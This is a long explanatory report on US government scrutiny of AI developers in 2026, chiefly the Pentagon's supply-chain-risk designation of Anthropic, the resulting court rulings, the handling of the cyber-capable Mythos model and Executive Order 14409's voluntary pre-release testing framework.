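# The Trump Administration's Scrutiny of the AI Industry in 2026

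## What was reported in June 2026, and the policy it departed from

In 2026 the administration of US President Donald Trump began to intervene in how American companies release and sell their artificial intelligence (AI) models, after spending its first year in office removing rules on the industry. It intervened first with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and later with other companies. Officials mostly cited national security.

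Wright's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* (2026), published by the technology site Gizmodo on 26 June, brought together the early cases. The latest was that OpenAI had delayed the general release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". Anthropic was in talks to end a ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had taken offline earlier that month after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a federal licence for any foreign user. Wright took most of the OpenAI account from other outlets, mainly The Information and Axios.

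Officials maintained that they acted purely for national security, but Wright doubted this in Anthropic's case. The company had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had then declared it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets a department shut a supplier out on security grounds. Cybersecurity experts had also called the concerns about Fable 5 overblown. This evidence is circumstantial, because a quarrel gives officials a motive but does not show that they acted on it. It also does not apply to OpenAI, with which Wright reports no comparable quarrel. An anonymous source quoted by Axios said the reason in OpenAI's case was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

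Gizmodo wrote in its standfirst that the administration "suddenly" had its eye on the industry. The word is fair given the earlier policy, although the shift was by then almost three months old. As late as 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that aimed to give AI companies largely free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

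### The hands-off policy of 2025

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers of advanced models to send the government the results of their own safety tests before release. The government did not run independent tests, and the news site Axios corrected its story *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) on this point. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he later confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later, he signed another order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

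At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, its model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said at the time that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

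The fullest statement of the policy was the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In it the White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", as quoted by Construction Dive, and told its budget office to find regulations to revise or repeal. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a "clear deregulatory stance". But AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists model evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities, so the administration had dropped the duty to report without giving up on government testing of AI.

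The White House also targeted state AI laws, backing a ten-year moratorium on them that the Senate stripped from a budget bill in July 2025. Anthropic had called the moratorium "too blunt", and afterwards endorsed a major AI bill in California. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to remarks from the company by accusing it of fear-mongering in pursuit of "regulatory capture", meaning regulation bent to its own advantage. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traces the dispute. Anthropic therefore had critics in the White House well before its quarrel with the Pentagon.

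Trump returned to the states on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he reached for indirect means:

- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
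- The Commerce Secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

The follow-through was patchy. The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). But agencies missed three 11 March deadlines, including the FTC's, according to the 24 April issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law requires developers and users of algorithms for services such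 as mortgage lending and student admissions to report on and prevent discriminatory results. The department argued that it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's was the only state law Trump had singled out in December, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), though the department did not say whether the case was the task force's work.

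"Hands-off", then, described how the administration treated companies. It was quite willing to use federal power against states that regulated them.

### Mythos

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them for a broad range of skills, and learning to read and write code also makes them better at finding mistakes in it. Some of those mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, steal its data or take control of it. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

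The shortage of people who could do this work well protected a lot of flawed software. A model that does it cheaply removes that protection from banks, hospitals and power grids at the same time, since they run much of the same software. Defenders can use the model too, but they have to fix every serious flaw and get the fix installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has missed.

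Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Over a few weeks, its staff had used Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

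The maintainers of all three programs had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without giving attackers the details now. Some critics accused the company of overhyping its product, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The patched flaws are good evidence that the ability is real, and the number found kept growing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

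Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. It committed up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic would not release models this capable more widely until it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky model.

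### How officials' views shifted

The government knew about Mythos before the public did. In March Anthropic's leaders described the system to the White House as an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved who are cited in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of their models a week before the announcement. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure that banks were preparing their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*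 (2026).

Ten days later Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company was then fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. According to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei* (2026), both sides tried to keep that dispute separate from the government's other dealings with Anthropic, and one official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products. Another official in the story complained that Anthropic was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government".

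The White House soon moved from interest in Mythos to some control over it, objecting when Anthropic proposed to raise the number of organisations with access to about 120. AFP, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House was worried about security and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hindering the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied any such shortage. The second worry shows that the government was also a customer. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) already had access, and Platformer reported that the agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The objection did not last. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after what it called close collaboration with the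 government and others.

By early May officials were discussing general rules, including an idea for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported the agreements alongside work on a possible executive order. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest in public, saying on 6 May that new models might have to be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

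The administration did not adopt anything as strict as drug regulation, which requires approval before sale. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to share certain models voluntarily. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) described it with the same label used for the earlier policy, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* likewise concluded that the advocates of rapid development still had the advantage. As written, the order was only a small reversal of that policy. But the ban on Anthropic's models and the request to OpenAI, which prompted Gizmodo's headline, went well beyond the order's voluntary terms.

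### Who can do what

Several federal offices took part in these decisions, and their powers differ a good deal.

- The Commerce Department, under Lutnick, administers export controls, the rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.
- CAISI, a part of Commerce, tests AI models by agreement with their developers and publishes some of its evaluations. It cannot forbid a release.
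- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies' work on it.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology and coordinates the AI Action Plan. Like Cairncross's office, it can ask companies for things but has no licensing power.
- The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June order it helps to design a classified test of models' hacking ability, as the law firm behind McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains.
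- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, sets the terms on which the armed forces buy AI and can designate a supplier a supply chain risk.
- The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and can demand documents and testimony from companies.

Bessent's Treasury does not directly oversee AI testing, yet he was the official Amazon contacted in June with its concerns about Anthropic's models. According to the 18 June issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson replied that the two men were working closely together.

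### A "shadow AI policy"

In the same week, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) argued that the White House was shaping the industry through interventions in individual companies, voluntary frameworks and executive actions, while saying that AI should not be regulated. An agency that wants to bind an industry ordinarily proposes a rule, takes comments and publishes a final text that companies can challenge in court. Axios wrote that there were instead "few published standards", and that companies had to navigate personalities and politics as much as policy.

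Working case by case had some merit. Congress had passed no national AI law, and within weeks Mythos had gone from the subject of a private warning to a concern for the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, far faster than agencies write rules. But the approach drew objections from more than one side. Some critics feared that officials would use reviews to punish models they considered "woke" or to extract favours, Platformer reported. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's own strategy for beating China, according to the 29 June issue of Axios' *AI+* (2026).

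The Axios description is a claim about procedure, and the record of each case can support or weaken it. The description is too harsh if officials applied one written threshold to comparable models, or stated in advance the conditions for lifting a restriction. It gains support wherever the government treated two companies with similar models differently and published no reason.

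## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was over contract terms, and it began months before the company announced Mythos.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

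By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted work such as offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

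In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A promise to conduct surveillance within the law gave him little assurance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules.

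The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had practical worries. He said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the military it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

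Michael had a good reason to look for another supplier, since no commander would want to call a software company during an operation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon make the change. The central question in the lawsuits was whether the government could do more than switch suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused in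 a public statement on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" on X. He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with it from that moment. Some agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

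### Two laws, and a claim beyond both

On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal findings. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each invoking a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

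The older law is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that foreign spies or other enemies could plant flaws in military technology. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. These systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The secretary may exclude a supplier from providing technology for such systems, including as a subcontractor. Before doing so, he must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain to Congress which ones he considered.

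The Pentagon used section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to exclude Claude from its information systems, for both its own staff and its contractors. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes the section as rarely used. It is the wider of the two laws because the risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and because it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. An agency must normally warn the supplier in advance, but can skip this step in urgent cases. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

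Hegseth's post went well beyond what either law allowed. A company that makes aircraft parts for the Air Force might use Claude only to write its advertisements. Section 3252 doesn't cover that use, since it excludes even equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a military contract. Yet the post required the company to give up either Claude or its military work. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of Hegseth's order, and argued that nobody should have taken it literally. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by giving work to other companies. Several law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

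Trump's ban on use by civilian agencies did not rest on the designations either. Section 3252 gives the defence secretary no authority over other agencies' suppliers, and the government had issued no exclusion order under the 2018 act when Wiley wrote its note.

### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The one in California challenged Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked all three, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, put Anthropic back on its contract lists.

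Lin's final ruling of 27 August made most of this permanent. She vacated the designation and barred the government from enforcing it or Hegseth's order to contractors.

The first was free speech. The government may not punish a company for protected speech, so Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was penalised only after it refused the clause.

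Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause would not have prevented the blacklisting.

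In March, a law professor had identified the difficulty with this argument in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). He wrote that refusing to take part in something is conduct, so punishing a refusal is not automatically punishing speech. But he thought the attacks on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" came close to an admission that officials also disliked what the company was expressing. The two courts later disagreed about whether the penalty was for the refusal or for the speech.

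The second part concerned due process, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees. The measures damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so the government had to hear from the company before imposing them unless the matter was urgent. Lin saw no urgency. She also thought a hearing could have changed the outcome, because Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about the technology. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

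The government then dropped the point and argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

The third part concerned section 3252 and the rules for agency decisions. Lin read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had negotiated openly. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of one. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. He finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

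Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruling for some agencies that had taken no final action.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defended the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Section 3252 is an awkward fit for that problem because it refers to adversaries and sabotage. Two judges in Washington thought the 2018 law fitted it better.

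### The D.C. Circuit case

In Anthropic's second lawsuit, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation therefore stayed in force, while Lin's injunction suspended the other one.

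Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could simply decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the court seemed doubtful. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The outcome depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that this had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. On Katsas's reading, the company was manipulating Claude to deny part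 of its function. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The court accepted that Anthropic influenced Claude through training instead, but pointed out that each new version would carry the company's choices and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever.

The Pentagon won on the remaining points as well:

- Hegseth was entitled to a clean break. He did not have to examine every use of Claude by every major contractor in search of a milder remedy.
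- If the Pentagon was wrong to skip advance notice, the error did no harm. It sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision. The need to act quickly also satisfied due process.
- Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but it was not the reason for the exclusion. The Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term it considered essential.

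Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it too must mean something deceptive and subversive, which would not describe an honest supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to give in to the secretary or be branded a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

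The majority's reading is broad. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, many of which the military could lawfully make. If that counts as manipulation, much of the industry fits the definition, and the main limit on the power is the secretary's own judgment about whom to exclude.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings have compatible results because each concerns a separate designation under a separate law. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and from the work that contractors do for it, but not to forbid those contractors to use Claude elsewhere. Civilian agencies no longer have to obey Trump's directive.

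The constitutional reasoning is much harder to reconcile. Michael's arguments were central to both cases. Lin concluded from them that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a clause. The D.C. Circuit also found enough urgency to excuse acting without notice, and Lin did not. They differed partly because Lin had to account for the two posts, with their insults and sweeping bans, whereas the appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems. The refusal of the clause adequately explains that exclusion, but not why a parts maker should have to stop using Claude for its advertisements. On that point Lin's account is more convincing.

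Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

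In California, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the outcome in Washington. An appeal of the August ruling was also expected, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The money and the classified work

The contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. The Congressional Research Service compares the $200 million with the company's run-rate revenue, an estimate of annual revenue based on current sales, which was $14 billion in February 2026 and passed $47 billion in May. The contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the February figure and 0.2% of the May figure. The public spending database listed only one other federal contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960.

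Anthropic was much more worried about its other customers. It told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched from Claude to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

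The government cited Anthropic's rapid growth as proof that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the broadest measures for most of that time. But the section 4713 designation was in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can afford to lose the Pentagon's own business. The publicity may have helped, since Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the two posts.

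Competitors gained a market that Anthropic had entered early. In June 2024, Anthropic had described itself as the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest. By 1 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services on its classified systems from eight technology companies, including Google and xAI but not Anthropic.

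## The June order on testing models before release

While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, the White House was working on a procedure for every developer of models like Mythos. Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In an executive order, the president can tell federal agencies how to use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them new powers over private companies.

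### The cancelled signing

The first reports came in early May. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), citing the New York Times, described a possible order to create an AI working group, along with a proposal for the government to review new models. Officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before. Hassett made his comparison with drug approval two days after these reports. According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), Wiles reportedly played down the comparison inside the administration.

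The president's advisers disagreed about how to respond to Mythos. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross saw it as a national security emergency. Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, said Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He concluded that the government should harden American systems and leave American companies alone. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were also competing for control of the testing. Outside the government, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing mandatory.

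The draft order would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them more widely. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

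Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He had spoken since the previous evening with Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had earlier signalled that he could accept the draft. He then began to worry that voluntary reviews would become mandatory in practice and that a future administration would abuse them, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Some of Nextgov's sources in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

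OpenAI broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90-day review period to 14 days. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government could have had six 90-day reviews running at once, and it was unclear whether CAISI had enough staff for them.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order. Trump settled on a compromise at a meeting on 1 June, which Bessent, Cairncross and Hegseth attended in person and Sacks joined by phone, according to Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026), in *Trump signs order designed to give government early look at powerful AI models*. He signed the order in private the next day.

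Politico had published the May draft, so outsiders could compare it with the signed order. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The 90 days had become 30, and the Commerce Secretary had joined the list of officials to consult. The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement was already in the draft, although Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as an addition. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, thought it a very small concession. The two texts support the view of Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, that Sacks won on the delay but lost overall, since Trump signed practically the same document.

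### What section 3 sets up

In section 3, Trump gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around it. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps protect civilian networks). They only had to consult Commerce, whose CAISI had done most of the government's testing until then.

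The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Benchmarks work better for hacking than for most other dangers. Just Security argues that a model either exploits a real vulnerability or does not, whereas experts still dispute how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The agencies must also set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The order does not give a figure for the threshold or set any criterion for size, cost or computing power. Only "advanced cyber capabilities" count, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

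The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon, but does not need their agreement. The sentence that gives the director this power grammatically refers to the threshold, but lawyers, including those at Arnold & Porter, read it as covering individual models too (*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026).

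Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ball called the secrecy a mistake, arguing that the public and the companies' employees have a right to know how the process works. A lobbyist quoted in Politico's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026) expected most developers to accept the secrecy on national security grounds, but to press for as much clarity as possible about which models qualify.

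Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its confidential information and intellectual property.
- It can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

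Many press accounts misreported the 30-day period. The Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* both described vetting for up to a month before public release. In the order's text, the period instead comes "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as The Washington Times (2026) correctly reported.

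The difference matters because the order sets no timetable for anything after the partners get the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set an end date for the early access. A developer and the government could in principle agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to several banks and software companies on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November.

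In August, the developer may ask the government whether the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for the answer. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners are due to receive it. Thirty days is the maximum, so the developer could also offer ten. Meanwhile, the developer and officials agree on the list of partners, who get the model on 1 October. If the government keeps its access, it will have had the model for 61 days when the public gets it. On the mistaken reading, the government's 30 days would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks had started using the model.

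The order does not specify what officials should do with their access. They would presumably look for dangerous abilities and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. If they found something alarming on 25 September, they could ask the developer to wait, but section 3 would not let them require it.

The developer may also decline to take part. It can then go ahead on 1 October with partners of its own choosing, or release the model straight to the public. The order contains no penalty for this, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or wants to become a trusted partner for someone else's model. Bannon also saw a risk to the developer's reputation if a model that had skipped the review went on to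 cause serious harm.

### Why the order did not rule out other laws

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This only stops an official from citing section 3 as the authority for a licence, and does not forbid requiring one under some other law.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, left out the words "in this section" and stated that "nothing shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing. Several newspapers and law firms also described the clause as a general ban. Anyone who relied on these summaries would have thought the order protected companies more than it did.

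Section 5(a) makes clear that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The same standard clause appears in the White House's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, so its inclusion doesn't show that anyone had AI licensing in mind. Still, Trump could have instructed agencies not to use their existing powers to license models, and he did not.

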